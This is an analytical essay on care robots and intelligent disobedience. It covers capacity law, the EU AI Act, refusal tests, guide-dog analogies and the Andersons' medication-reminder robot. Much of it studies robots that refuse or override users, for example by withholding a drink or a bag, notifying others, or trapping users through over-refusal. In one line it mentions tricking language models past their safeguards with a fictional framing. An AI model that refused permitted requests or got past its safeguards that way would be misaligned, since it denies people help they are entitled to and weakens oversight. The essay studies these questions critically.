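The definition is probably too broad. Read literally, it covers a robot that slows down near rugs to protect a user who has never noticed it doing so, and hardly anyone would object to that. The definition needs to be limited to aims that the user would mind if she knew about them. The paper presents a framework and does not measure how often designers make such assumptions.

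Liedo uses the term "masked ageism" for well-meant prejudice, such as assuming that all older people want help with cooking. She recommends adapting each robot to its user, with the user's participation. In *Robots in aged care* (2015), Sparrow argues that older people are not respected when other people's design choices shape the options available to them. A woman might, for example, be able to choose between a robot that reports to her daughter and no robot at all, but have had no say in what the options would be.

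### What the law requires

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, carers and doctors must presume that an adult has capacity. She lacks it for a particular decision only if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. Nobody may treat her as lacking capacity merely because her decision is unwise. An adult with capacity can therefore refuse treatment, even if she may die as a result.

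Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as some medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). A robot that only chats and gives reminders may not count as high-risk, but one that read people's emotions from their faces probably would, because emotion recognition is on the Act's list.

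Neither law settles how a care robot should treat a competent person who says no. The right to refuse treatment does not include a right to have a robot fetch whisky, and the Mental Capacity Act does not limit how often a robot may repeat a reminder. Article 14 ensures that a human can stop the robot, but that human need not be the person it serves. A nursing home could comply with the article while its staff used a robot to keep a competent resident in her room.

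### Dementia and changing capacity

Liedo limits her view to competent users and says that someone who loses capacity is no longer a suitable user for this type of robot. Removing the robot could deprive the person of a familiar helper just when they need more help. There may also be no particular day on which they lose capacity. Under the Mental Capacity Act, capacity concerns one decision at one time, so a person may be able to choose their lunch but not to sell their house, and may understand what their tablets are for in the morning but not in the evening. A person who can remember the relevant information only briefly can still have capacity.

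A robot can allow for this without judging his capacity itself. It can explain the tablets again, raise a decision at the time of day when he usually thinks most clearly, and call someone who knows him if he seems confused. Although Ghosh and colleagues are suspicious of paternalism, they accept that good care for people with dementia can involve going against their decisions to keep them safe.

Relational accounts of autonomy offer a way to respect people who can no longer speak for themselves. Kropf (2025), in *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots*, argues that friends and relatives can help identify a person's wishes, preserve his autonomy by acting on his earlier values, and take responsibility for their decisions by giving reasons for them. A robot could help by detecting that he wants to walk and accompanying him along the corridor, or by passing his request to a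 nurse. Kropf restricts these claims to early dementia, when people can still interact with the robot.

Kropf goes further when discussing someone who is about to fall out of a chair. Kropf argues that a nurse who did nothing would be neglectful, so a robot may step in too, and that doing so would even strengthen the person's relational autonomy. This is convincing if the person is sliding off the seat, because they have not chosen to fall. But if they are trying to stand up and the robot holds them down, they lose a choice, even if they are safer. It may still be right to hold them, but calling this a gain in autonomy hides that loss. The relational account is more useful for finding out what someone wants than for justifying force.

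A person's earlier values can also conflict with their present ones. A lifelong vegetarian with dementia might happily eat a ham sandwich. Her daughter may be right that she would once have been horrified, but she enjoys it now. The Mental Capacity Act requires whoever decides for a person who lacks capacity to consider both past and present wishes, and it does not rank them. Her family might reasonably stop ordering ham, but it is hard to see why a robot should take the sandwich from her.

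### Addiction and wishes recorded in advance

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, as Formosa summarises him, holds that people act autonomously when they act on desires they want to have. By this standard, a man who hates wanting to drink does not drink autonomously, while a man who is content with his drinking does, yet both would give a robot the same order for a drink. Legal capacity requires that a person can weigh what he knows. A craving could be strong enough to prevent this, but a diagnosis of alcoholism does not prove that it does. A robot that treated every order for a drink from a man with this diagnosis as invalid would deny him the presumption of capacity that other adults have. Refusing him could also be dangerous, since a heavy drinker who stops suddenly may have seizures.

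The problem changes if he has asked for help. Suppose that on Monday, sober, he tells the robot not to bring him whisky even if he begs for it, and on Friday he begs for it. The principle that a robot should leave his decision alone does not settle which decision it should follow. Draper and Sorell think it reasonable to hold users to agreements they made before the robot arrived, which supports following Monday's instruction. The Mental Capacity Act supports granting Friday's request, at least by analogy, because an adult's advance refusal of treatment takes effect only once they lose capacity, and until then they may withdraw it.

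One solution is to let him cancel Monday's instruction after a delay he chose himself, perhaps until the next morning. He could still change his mind, but not in the middle of a craving. During the delay, the robot should enforce only what he asked for. Telling it not to fetch whisky does not give it permission to lock the cabinet or ring his sister.

Advance wishes fit dementia better, because the person may later be unable to make the decision afresh. A woman might write that if she starts wandering outside at night, the robot may alert her son. But she cannot foresee everything. Under the Act, an advance refusal of treatment does not apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances the person did not anticipate would have affected their decision. A robot that followed the woman's note exactly might miss such a change, so somebody who knows her should review the note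 from time to time.

### Danger to other people

The argument for letting people make their own mistakes does not extend to mistakes that mainly endanger others. If a woman refuses a pill for infectious tuberculosis, her neighbours are at risk, and the robot may tell her doctor. It still may not hide the drug in her food, because the doctor can protect the neighbours in other ways.

The extra work that relatives take on is a different matter from their worry. After Louis spent several hours on the floor, he was ill in bed for days, and his daughters-in-law took turns to sit with him. Draper and Sorell think relatives' interests should play some part in negotiations about the robot, because Louis depends on their goodwill. Participants tended to agree, but only about interests directly related to the care that relatives give. They did not think relatives could interfere with how he lives just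 to protect their inheritance. The daughters-in-law could reasonably tell Louis that they will help less if he refuses alerts, but not set the robot to send alerts secretly. Most choices inconvenience somebody, and Louis would have few left if inconvenience were enough to overrule him.

### Applying the view to the three cases

The robot should accept the competent patient's refusal of her pill. It may ask whether she would like to hear the risks again or speak to her doctor, and it may offer the pill at the next usual time. It should not keep pressing her, and it should notify the doctor only if she has agreed to this. Draper and Sorell would allow an alarm at some level of danger, which departs from putting autonomy first.

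The robot may tell the man with alcoholism how much he has drunk today and offer to call someone he trusts, but it may not lock the cabinet or contact his family without telling him. If he still wants the drink and has made no earlier arrangement, the robot should normally bring it, especially if he cannot get to the cabinet himself. Some of the ACCOMPANY participants would probably object, because they thought of the robot as a kind of nurse when they discussed Louis's poker, and a nurse would not be expected to pour whisky. Those who thought of it as a servant would expect it to do as it was told.

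A robot guiding a blind pedestrian should stop at the kerb when traffic is coming. Holding him back for a moment serves the choice he made, which was to cross safely. The robot should tell him at once why it has stopped, and go forward when the road is clear. If he heard the warning and still ordered it into the traffic, the danger to drivers would be reason enough to refuse.

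## The view that robots should be able to refuse

Even people who think a person's choice should prevail want a guide robot to stop at the kerb when a car is coming. Some roboticists go further and argue that a robot that always obeys is unsafe in any setting, because people often give orders without knowing all the facts. In his Scientific American essay *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say "No"*, the roboticist Matthias Scheutz gives examples in which nobody means any harm. A forgetful owner tells a robot to wash clothes that have just come out of the washing machine, or someone tells a car to back down the drive while the dog is asleep behind it. Scheutz concludes that robots must be able to "disobey in order to obey".

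The dog's owner would take the order back if she knew what the car's sensors had detected, so a refusal serves her own wishes. It is harder to justify refusing someone who knows the facts and still wants the order carried out.

### Five tests for accepting a command

Robots have long been able to report that they cannot do something. In *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, Briggs and Scheutz (2015) wanted them to refuse for other reasons too, and listed five conditions a command should meet before a robot accepts it. Suppose a woman in the lounge of a care home feels cold and tells a robot to fetch the blanket from the room next to hers.

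1. **Knowledge.** Does the robot know how to do this? It needs a routine for fetching things and a way to recognise a blanket.
2. **Capacity.** Is it physically able to? A broken gripper would rule this out.
3. **Goal priority and timing.** Can it do it right now? It may be halfway down the corridor with another resident's walking frame.
4. **Social role and obligation.** Does its role oblige it to do this for her? Fetching things for residents is probably part of its job, unless the manager has told it to stay in the lounge.
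5. **Normative permissibility.** Would it violate any norm? The blanket belongs to the woman's neighbour, who is asleep under it.

The robot should refuse because of the fifth test, and knowing the reason is useful to her. If the robot were busy, she could wait, but since the blanket belongs to someone else, she should ask for a different one.

Hardly anyone objects to the first three tests. In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues defend the other two with examples of robots that lack them. One robot follows a stranger who says "follow me" in the street. Another, asked by a contractor for one more floor plank, rips a board off the neighbour's fence. A third leaves its post in the common area of a care home because a resident says she needs help in her room. Briggs and colleagues count this as a mistake too, but this example is less convincing. The robot may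 be right to stay, but it should at least find out what is wrong and call someone.

In the 2015 program, one rule combines the last two tests:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

The robot adopts a person's wish as a goal if it is obliged to carry it out and has no permission to decline. Obligations come from roles. The robot is obliged to carry out a supervisor's wishes, except for certain goals that only an administrator can set. It has permission to decline if carrying out the wish could harm anyone, including the robot itself.

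Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the program on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, facing a drop. When the operator told it to walk forward, its sonar detected no support ahead, so it refused and gave that reason. The operator repeated the order, and the robot objected that walking forward was unsafe. The operator then promised to catch it. The robot agreed, and it walked forward when ordered again.

The operator succeeded by changing the facts, since a step is much less dangerous if somebody is waiting to catch you. But the robot had only the operator's word for this, and a robot that can be persuaded by good reasons can also be deceived by false ones.

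### From guide dogs to robots

Much of this work takes the guide dog as its model. *Seeing Eye Dogs*, by the American guide-dog school The Seeing Eye, describes how handler and dog cross a street. The handler listens to the traffic and says "forward" when it is moving parallel to the crossing. The dog watches for cars that turn or run the light, and if it sees one, it disobeys until the way is clear, which the school calls intelligent disobedience. Trainers teach this by staging hazards. In an example from Israel Guide Dog Center's *What Is Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), a handler says "forward" just as a silent electric scooter goes by, and the trainers praise the dog for waiting. The handler still decides where to go, and the dog decides only whether it is safe to move yet.

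Some handlers can also overcome a dog's refusal. *GDF's step refusal*, a message on a mailing list for guide-dog users, describes a routine for stairs. The dog should not move when the handler first says "forward". The handler then steps down with the left foot, which shows the dog that the handler knows about the stairs. When the handler repeats the command, the dog goes down. According to the message, many of the school's graduates change or skip the routine.

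Blind people differ over how far a robot guide should give way to them. In *Understanding Expectations for a Robotic Guide Dog for Visually Impaired People*, Kim, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 18 blind or partially sighted people walk indoors with a four-legged robot. It used two gaits, one of which yielded more when somebody pushed or pulled the robot. Of the twelve participants who had a preference, nine wanted the robot to yield less because a yielding guide felt unreliable. But three participants liked the more yielding gait because they could stop or redirect the robot, for instance when a door was closing. The study did not test how the robot should respond to a dangerous order.

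Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, extends the idea from guide dogs to AI systems in general, using a five-step model she developed with Peter Stone. The robot has standing objectives, such as keeping its handler safe. It works out what the handler wants now, and how the handler plans to get it. It then checks whether the plan conflicts with its objectives and, if so, mediates by asking a question, proposing another plan or disobeying. Working out the handler's plan, the third step, goes beyond Briggs and Scheutz's tests, which deal with one command at a time. For example, a guide robot might recognise that the next turn is safe but that the route leads to a crossing its handler cannot manage, and suggest another route before they get there.

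Mirsky also ranks artificial agents by how much they decide for themselves, and gives an example of disobedience at each level.

| Level | Example of an agent | Example of disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | A factory arm that repeats fixed motions | None, though it may seem to disobey if a motor fails |
| 1: support | A grammar checker that suggests corrections | Corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion |
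| 2: occasional autonomy | A robot vacuum cleaner | Refuses to go on cleaning when a small animal is in its path |
| 3: limited autonomy | A surgical robot that can stitch a wound but hands difficulties back to the surgeon | Pauses the surgeon's own stitching when it detects unexpected bleeding |
| 4: full autonomy under constraints | A warehouse robot that supervisors can redirect | Crosses a restricted zone in an emergency |
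| 5: full autonomy | A digital agronomist that runs a farm | Switches the farm to a type of plant outside its mission |

A guide dog works at level 2 when it refuses to cross and at level 3 when it pulls its handler away from an obstacle.

The levels measure how freely the machine acts, not how much it interferes with a person. Only the vacuum cleaner simply refuses an order. The surgical robot overrides a person by stopping what they are doing, and the grammar checker does so by changing a document after its author has said no. The grammar checker also fits badly with Mirsky's description of level 1, where the user decides whether to accept a correction. The success of guide dogs at kerbs therefore gives little support to the higher levels, where a farmer would probably not consider software that replaced the wheat with strawberries a good teammate.

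Mirsky herself thinks that research should begin with cases where people and machines fully share their objectives, that the limits of the machine's freedom should be clear, and that human designers should keep ultimate control. But the designers' control may not help the user whom the robot is disobeying. She also warns that people already trick language models into ignoring their safeguards, for example by presenting a harmful request as fiction. A machine that can decide to disobey its user might also be persuaded to disobey its safety rules.

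### The bag in the care home

*ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) applies the five-step model on paper to Mohammed, a care home resident with respiratory problems and depression. He misses smoking, which the home forbids. He asks a robot to help him relax and to fetch a bag from another room. The bag may contain cigarettes, so the robot offers him chewing gum that is already to hand. When he insists on the bag, the robot concludes that he wants to smoke. Because this conflicts with its standing objective of protecting his health, it refuses and suggests meditation, gum or a talk with a nurse.

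Paster and colleagues admit that the robot could be wrong about the bag, which might contain a phone that Mohammed wants to use for entertainment. The robot could address this by asking him what he wants from the bag. They also admit to assuming that he shares the aim of protecting his health, when he might prefer to smoke.

The second admission undermines the comparison with a guide dog. The dog can see a car that its handler has not noticed, and both want to get across alive. Mohammed presumably knows what smoking does to his lungs. If he still wants a cigarette, he and the robot disagree about what matters, and better sensors would not resolve that disagreement. The home's ban is a better reason to refuse to help him smoke, but not a reason to keep his bag from him. The robot could bring it and remind him that he is not allowed to smoke there.

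### When a user may insist

The fullest account of when a user may insist comes from Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*. They hold that a machine that always does as it is told may be unsafe, but that it is irresponsible never to let people have the last word. They describe the life cycle of a command that a robot can refuse:

1. The robot receives the command and considers it before acting.
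2. It checks whether the command is feasible, then whether it is safe, then whether it breaks a legal, ethical or social norm, and finally whether carrying it out would be an efficient use of the robot.
3. It either accepts the command or refuses it and gives its reasons.
4. If the user insists, the robot deliberates again, taking into account the user's authority and arguments.

Examining every order in this way would be slow. A robot could instead examine only the kinds of order its designers have listed, or start checking when something crosses a threshold, such as when its battery runs low or a breach of a norm is possible. It could also learn from experience which orders need checking.

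Slavkovik and colleagues use ten examples to sort the grounds for refusal into three types: objective, normative and practical. Objective grounds are evidence that the robot cannot or should not comply, such as an empty fridge or a nearby patient going into cardiac arrest. A robot has normative grounds to refuse an order to send phishing emails, and a cleaning robot has practical grounds to refuse to mop up a spill when the schedule gives that floor to another robot.

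They then set out which refusals a user may countermand.

| Ground for refusal | May the user countermand it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The task is not feasible | No | There is no food in the house for a sandwich |
| Danger to the user | Yes | A frail man wants the robot to hold a ladder while he climbs it |
| Danger to the environment, including other people | No | A factory robot would hit a worker nearby |
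| Danger to the machine | In an emergency | A passenger wants a robot taxi to drive off-road |
| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes | A passenger wants an illegal U-turn |
| Inefficiency | In an emergency | The spill is another robot's job |

Users may accept a danger to themselves, but bystanders get no chance to consent to a danger someone else chooses for them. It is less clear whether users may accept damage to the robot, because they may not own it and a damaged robot may be unable to protect anyone.

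### Giving reasons

Slavkovik and colleagues require a robot to justify every refusal by showing why it could not have decided otherwise. If a task has failed, the robot should report what it tried and what happened. If it refuses on safety grounds, it must provide a safety analysis, and if it is too busy, it must explain why its other responsibilities come first. If it objects to breaking a norm, it should also give the reason behind the norm. The user can then judge whether insisting makes sense. For example, if a robot refuses to enter the garden because the door is locked, the user can tell it that she has just unlocked the door.

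Paster and colleagues point out that explaining a refusal can expose another resident's private information. If a robot refuses to take a woman to see her friend because the friend has an infection, it should not tell her about the infection. It could say that it has a reason it cannot share, and then call a nurse.

People seem to welcome refusals of dangerous orders. In *When Robots Say No*, 54 people, mostly young and living in Ukraine, rated a robot's responses to risky requests. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average trust rating was 2.84 when the robot obeyed, 6.11 when it refused and expressed concern about harm, and 6.20 when it refused and offered a safer alternative. Nobody saw a refusal without a reason, so the study cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of refusing. All the requests were also clearly dangerous, which makes obeying look reckless.

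In the same paper's simulations, the robots that caused less harm also made more unjustified refusals. A robot that obeyed every command caused harm on 70 per cent of risky ones. One that refused whenever its estimate of the risk passed a fixed limit caused harm on 26 per cent, and 91 per cent of its refusals were justified. A trained agent caused harm on only 0.5 per cent, but it refused almost twice as often as the robot with the fixed limit, and only 78 per cent of its refusals were justified. If real robots behave similarly, making them safer will also make them refuse many harmless orders, so users will need a way to insist.

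Users may not insist often enough when a robot refuses. Briggs and colleagues describe the 2014 experiment on robot distress, in which people told a Nao robot to knock over towers of coloured cans. The robot had just built the red tower, and it protested when they told it to knock that one down. If they persisted, it eventually complied. Roughly a third to a half of the participants ended the task before the robot stopped refusing, although a hidden human controlled it and only a tower of cans was at stake. If people give in this easily when so little is at stake, a dependent person may well stop asking for a drink of water that a robot has wrongly classed as unsafe.

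### Accepting liability for a wrong

Slavkovik and colleagues would require a user who overrides a robot's refusal to show that they have the authority to do so and to accept liability for the result. If the robot objected on normative grounds, the user would also have to contest the objection in a dialogue. The researchers regard machines as tools that extend people's will, and conclude that people should be able to make a machine break a norm if they understand the breach and accept liability for it.

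This conflicts with Scheutz's rule that robots should never perform illegal actions. His rule is too strict when a passenger needs an illegal U-turn to reach a hospital in time, but the 2026 table may be too permissive. Taken literally, it would let a user force the robot to send the phishing emails, because the robot's refusal rests on an ethical objection. The people who lost their savings would not have consented to this, just as a worker does not consent to being hit by a factory robot. Holding the user liable might compensate the victims for some of the damage, but it would not mean that they had consented, and a fraudster who does not expect to be caught will readily accept liability.

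The best defence is that the robot checks safety before norms. If "danger to the environment" includes every serious harm to other people, the robot will refuse to send the emails on safety grounds and the user cannot override the refusal. The breaches that reach the normative check will then be mostly minor or victimless, such as a U-turn on an empty street or a phone call after a care home's curfew. Letting a human decide these is reasonable because a robot may misapply a rule, some rules are silly, and people have always been able to break a rule and answer for it afterwards.

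However, Slavkovik and colleagues illustrate danger to the environment with examples of physical injury, so the defence changes the table somewhat. They also illustrate danger to the user with a medical robot that refuses a risky operation a surgeon thinks necessary. The surgeon is the user, but the patient bears the risk. The table would therefore forbid the surgeon to insist, even if the patient had agreed to the operation. It would be better to ask who would bear the harm and whether that person has accepted it.

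If every countermand transfers liability from the manufacturer to the user, the manufacturer also has an incentive to build a robot that objects to everything. A frail man who has to accept liability whenever he wants to use the stairs would bear the company's risks as well as his own. He should be liable only for the danger the robot warned him about. If he insists on whisky, he is responsible for the hangover, but not for an injury caused by the robot dropping the bottle on his foot. If he cannunderstand the danger, his agreement should not transfer any liability.

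### Does the table fit the guide dog?

The first of the ten examples is a robot guide dog at a pedestrian crossing. The light is green and its blind owner tells it to go, but a driver is running the red light. Slavkovik and colleagues write that in such cases the human "should not have a choice". Yet their table lets users overrule refusals that protect the users from danger.

One could reconcile the two by saying that the driver is also in danger, and that users cannot overrule a refusal that protects others. This holds in the kerb case, but almost any serious accident puts someone else at some risk, if only the people who come to help. If small risks to others were enough to stop users from overruling a refusal, users could hardly ever accept a danger to themselves.

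A better defence is that people should have to understand a danger before they can insist that a robot proceed, just as they must understand a breach before they can make it break a norm. The blind owner does not know about the car, and saying "forward" again would not show that he does. The car would have passed before the robot could explain and he could reply. On stairs there is time, and the handler's left foot shows that she knows about the drop. The table's "yes" should therefore mean that users can insist once they have understood the danger. At the kerb, the owner cannot insist for a few seconds because he cannot yet make an informed choice.

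### When a refusal amounts to an override

If a bedridden man's robot refuses to bring him the whisky from his own kitchen, he goes without, just as he would if the robot had locked the cabinet.

One reason to think this refusal isn't an override is that the robot has not made him worse off. Without a robot, he would still be lying there with no whisky. A neighbour who declines to fetch it has not interfered with him either, even if he has no other neighbours.

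But care robots often take over work that people used to do. If a carer used to visit at six and pour him a drink, and the health service stopped her visits when the robot arrived, the robot's refusal denies him help he used to get. The neighbour can also justify refusing because she has her own use for the evening, or perhaps on grounds of conscience. A current robot gives up nothing when it fetches a bottle, so its refusal has to be justified by someone else's reasons.

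The distinction between refusing and blocking almost disappears for machines that do the work of a person's body. If a powered wheelchair refuses to go into the garden, it has technically only declined an instruction, but a user who cannot go without it has to stay indoors, as he would if someone had locked the door.

Hornig and Mirsky (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, make a similar point with a formal model. A human, called the leader, proposes each action, and a robot either allows it or blocks it, leaving everything as it was. They warn of "safety traps", in which the robot prevents every harm indefinitely but the human never reaches the goal. In the model, the robot scores a point for each harmful order it blocks and nothing when the human succeeds, so it scores more by keeping the human in the trap. The human can avoid the trap if a safe route to the goal exists, but the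 man in bed has no such route if the robot classes whisky itself as harmful.

A refusal therefore amounts to an override when the person has a claim to the thing and no other way to get it in time. This covers the whisky and Mohammed's bag, but not the neighbour's blanket, because the woman in the lounge had no claim to it, however cold she was. It also explains why even being refused a biscuit is serious for someone who depends on the robot, whereas an able-bodied man can get up and take one.

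The robot can often refuse without overriding anyone if it promptly passes the request to a person who can grant it. Mohammed could then ask a nurse for his bag, and go to the manager if she also refused. A message that nobody reads until morning would not be enough. When the danger is only to the user, the countermand is a simpler remedy, but the people who need it most may find it hardest to use. A woman whose speech is slow after a stroke should not have to argue for her request. If she has been told of the danger and appears to understand it, repeating the request should be enough.

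### Applying the view to the three cases

The competent patient who declines her pill gives the robot no order, so the view that robots should be able to refuse orders matters here only if someone else gives one. For example, a nurse might tell the robot to hide the pill in the patient's porridge. That order fails the test of permissibility, and the robot should refuse it. Under the 2026 table, the nurse could apparently still insist by accepting liability for an unethical act. The nurse should not be able to do this, because the patient would bear the consequences and has already declined the pill.

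In one of the ten examples, which closely resembles the case of the man with alcoholism, a robot refuses to bring its owner a beer because he is an alcoholic. Slavkovik and colleagues rank six of their examples by how acceptable it would be for a person to reject the robot's refusal, and the beer ranks second, after the spill on the floor. The robot may therefore object and explain why, but it should bring the drink if he understands the danger and insists. Under Paster and colleagues' approach, the robot would probably keep refusing and suggest other ways to relax. If he cannot get to the cabinet, continuing to refuse would be an override, and the argument for refusal would not be enough to justify it.

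This view and the view that the person's choice should prevail agree that the guide robot at the kerb should wait until the car has passed. If the robot is wrong, the blind pedestrian normally loses only a few seconds. But if it keeps mistaking a parked van for traffic, he could be stuck there all afternoon, so he needs to be able to ask for another crossing or for a person who can look through the robot's camera and tell it to go.

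## The view that robots should sometimes intervene for a person's own good

A robot that may only refuse orders cannot help a woman who forgets her heart tablets or a man who stays on the sofa until his legs swell, because neither has given it an order. Some researchers therefore want robots to act without being asked in such cases, by reminding people, urging them or telling somebody else, even if the person would rather be left alone.

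### Why a robot might need some authority

The most obvious reason to intervene is to prevent harm. Wilson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Supporting Human Autonomy in a Robot-Assisted Medication Sorting Task*, cite a 2001 report that attributed 26 per cent of admissions at an Australian hospital to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. There may also be no human around to notice a missed dose. Brenda Marquis started looking into robots because she could not find enough home carers in New Hampshire. The Los Angeles Times attributes a national shortage of carers to low wages, high turnover and demanding workloads.

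People also regret failing to do things they meant to do. Dukakis (2025), in *Denver researchers say robot companions can improve senior citizens' quality of life*, interviewed Maja Mataric, whose team left robots in older people's homes to get the residents to sit less. Mataric said that within a couple of days, people were standing up before the robot told them to, which earned them an extra joke. They were sad when the team took the robots back.

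Someone who forgets a pill has not decided to skip it, so a reminder does not go against their considered wishes. Wilson and colleagues designed a robot to help with a different mistake, putting pills in the wrong place in a weekly grid. It gives only as much help as the person needs, because too much could make them dependent and too little would leave them unable to finish. It must never touch the pills or the person. A robot's authority is harder to justify when someone remembers the pill and does not want it.

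### The Andersons' medication robot

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, programmed a robot for that harder case. Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* describes how their Nao robot brings a patient her medicine, reminds her to take it and, when necessary, emails an overseer, typically a doctor. They assume the patient is a competent adult.

The theory behind the robot comes from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who argued in 1930 that people have several prima facie duties, each binding unless another outweighs it. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch ought to go, but should break the promise if a neighbour needs driving to hospital. Ross offered no formula for such conflicts and thought that people could see in each case which duty should take priority. The Andersons wanted a rule that a robot could apply to three duties: to prevent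 harm, to benefit the patient and to respect her autonomy. The robot can violate the third by reminding her too often or notifying the overseer too soon.

The overseer tells the robot when the patient should take the medicine, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, and how many hours that harm would take to develop. The overseer also enters the medicine's greatest benefit and how long the patient would take to lose it. The robot uses these entries to calculate how far each possible action satisfies or violates each duty, and the numbers change as the hours pass. If missing a dose could do considerable harm within four hours, the robot will notify the doctor much sooner than if the same harm would take two days.

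In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) imagine a resident who is busy talking when a robot reminds him to take his medicine, and who says he will take it later. Only his comfort is at stake, so the robot accepts this and goes back to its rounds. By the second reminder, a doctor has indicated that the resident will soon be in a lot of pain without the medicine. When he ignores the robot, it explains why it cannot accept another delay. He still doesn't answer, so it fetches a nurse.

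### One decision in numbers

A later version of the robot can also warn a patient before it notifies anyone. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, includes a table that scores six actions against seven duties at a moment when the robot should remind a patient. A positive score means the action satisfies the duty, and a negative score means it violates the duty.

| Duty | Remind | Warn | Notify | Remind minus notify |
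|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour commitments | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Maintain readiness | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Minimise harm to the patient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximise good to the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Minimise time without interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respect autonomy | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Prevent immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reminding scores two points higher than notifying on both commitments and autonomy, but one point lower on readiness, presumably because it uses up the battery. The robot compares its actions in pairs like this, sorts all six and carries out the best one, which here is reminding. The scores depend on what the robot has perceived, including whether the patient has refused her medicine or ignored a warning, so notifying can rank first later.

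### How the robot learns its principle

To sort the actions, the robot needs a principle for deciding which of two sets of scores is better. The simplest would give each duty a fixed weight and add up the results. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, reject this, citing their own earlier proof that fixed weights cannot capture how the duties are related. Their program, GenEth, learns a set of thresholds from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases. They illustrate it with a car that can take control from its driver:

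1. GenEth starts with a principle so permissive that it counts every action as preferable to every other.
2. An ethicist enters a case in which the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. The car should leave the driver alone, which is two points better for the driver's autonomy than taking control and no different in other respects.
3. GenEth reverses the case to produce a wrong answer, and raises its thresholds until the principle excludes the wrong answer but still includes the right one. An action can now be preferable only if it is at most one point worse for autonomy.
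4. The ethicist enters a second case, in which the driver keeps drifting out of the lane. The car should take control, which is two points better for staying in lane and two points worse for autonomy. No single set of thresholds fits both verdicts, so GenEth adds an alternative: an action is also preferable if it is at least one point better for staying in lane. It tightens the first rule too, so that the rule no longer favours letting the driver drift.

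If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth detects a contradiction. The ethicist then has to name a relevant difference between the cases or use a wider range of scores.

For medicine, Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give the principle that GenEth learned. Scores for harm and autonomy run from −1 to +1, and scores for benefit from −2 to +2. Notifying the overseer is preferable to not notifying if at least one of these conditions holds:

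- Notifying is at least 1 point better for preventing harm.
- Notifying is at least 3 points better for benefit.
- Notifying is at most 1 point worse for harm, at most 3 points worse for benefit and at most 1 point worse for autonomy.

Suppose a patient refuses a drug that would make her slightly more comfortable. Notifying the overseer might score 0 for harm, +1 for benefit and −1 for autonomy, while not notifying would score 0, −1 and +1. The differences are 0, +2 and −2, which meet none of the conditions, so the robot tells nobody. If the benefit were twice as large, the differences would be 0, +4 and −2, and the robot would notify the overseer.

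### The action the Andersons left out

Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Towards a Principle-Based Healthcare Agent*, explain in a note that they ruled out a maximum violation of autonomy because they would not force a patient to take a recommended treatment. They count trying again to change her mind as a minimal violation. Their robot can therefore report a patient's refusal, but it never forces her to take medication.

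The designers imposed this limit, and the robot does not derive it by weighing duties. The first condition for notifying does not mention autonomy, so if an engineer added holding the patient down to the robot's possible actions and applied the same condition, the robot would prefer force whenever force prevented one more point of harm. The Andersons could prevent this by giving GenEth some verdicts against force so that it learned a stricter principle. A manufacturer that copied only the existing principle would have no protection against this use of force.

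### Who decides the scores?

One objection to the whole method is that duties are too different to measure against each other. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, imagine a company that raises its share price by testifying falsely against a manager and sending her to prison. If 10,000 shareholders each gain one point, the violation of her autonomy has to count for 10,001 points to outweigh their gains. If there were only one shareholder, two points would be enough, even though the company does the same thing to the manager.

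The Andersons have a partial answer, because their robot never adds points for one duty to points for another. A principle made of thresholds can include a minimum for autonomy that no amount of benefit overrides. But the medication principle has no such minimum when harm is at stake, and its scale for harm is too coarse to distinguish a bad night from a stroke. The doctor also supplies the figures, and none of them covers how much an activity matters to the patient. A pianist, for example, might refuse a drug because it makes her hands shake, but the figures would not include how much she values playing.

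Hooker and Kim also deny that notifying the overseer violates autonomy. On their account, you violate someone's autonomy by interfering with her plans of action. The patient may prefer her doctor not to know, but that preference is not a plan of action, and she can still do everything she planned to do. Their account seems too narrow. A woman might keep quiet about a missed pill so that her daughter will not cancel a holiday, and a message to the daughter would ruin that plan.

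### Do ethicists have any authority over the patient?

The Andersons rely on ethicists because they think long and deep thought about ethics produces expertise. To test their principles, they asked five ethicists 28 questions about four kinds of dilemma. The ethicists' answers matched the program's 123 times out of 140, or 88 per cent. But 60 per cent of the questions were cases the program had learned from, and one of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that ethicist, the figure is 95 out of 112, or about 85 per cent. The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind or accept her decision, which is very close to the question a robot faces when a patient refuses a pill.

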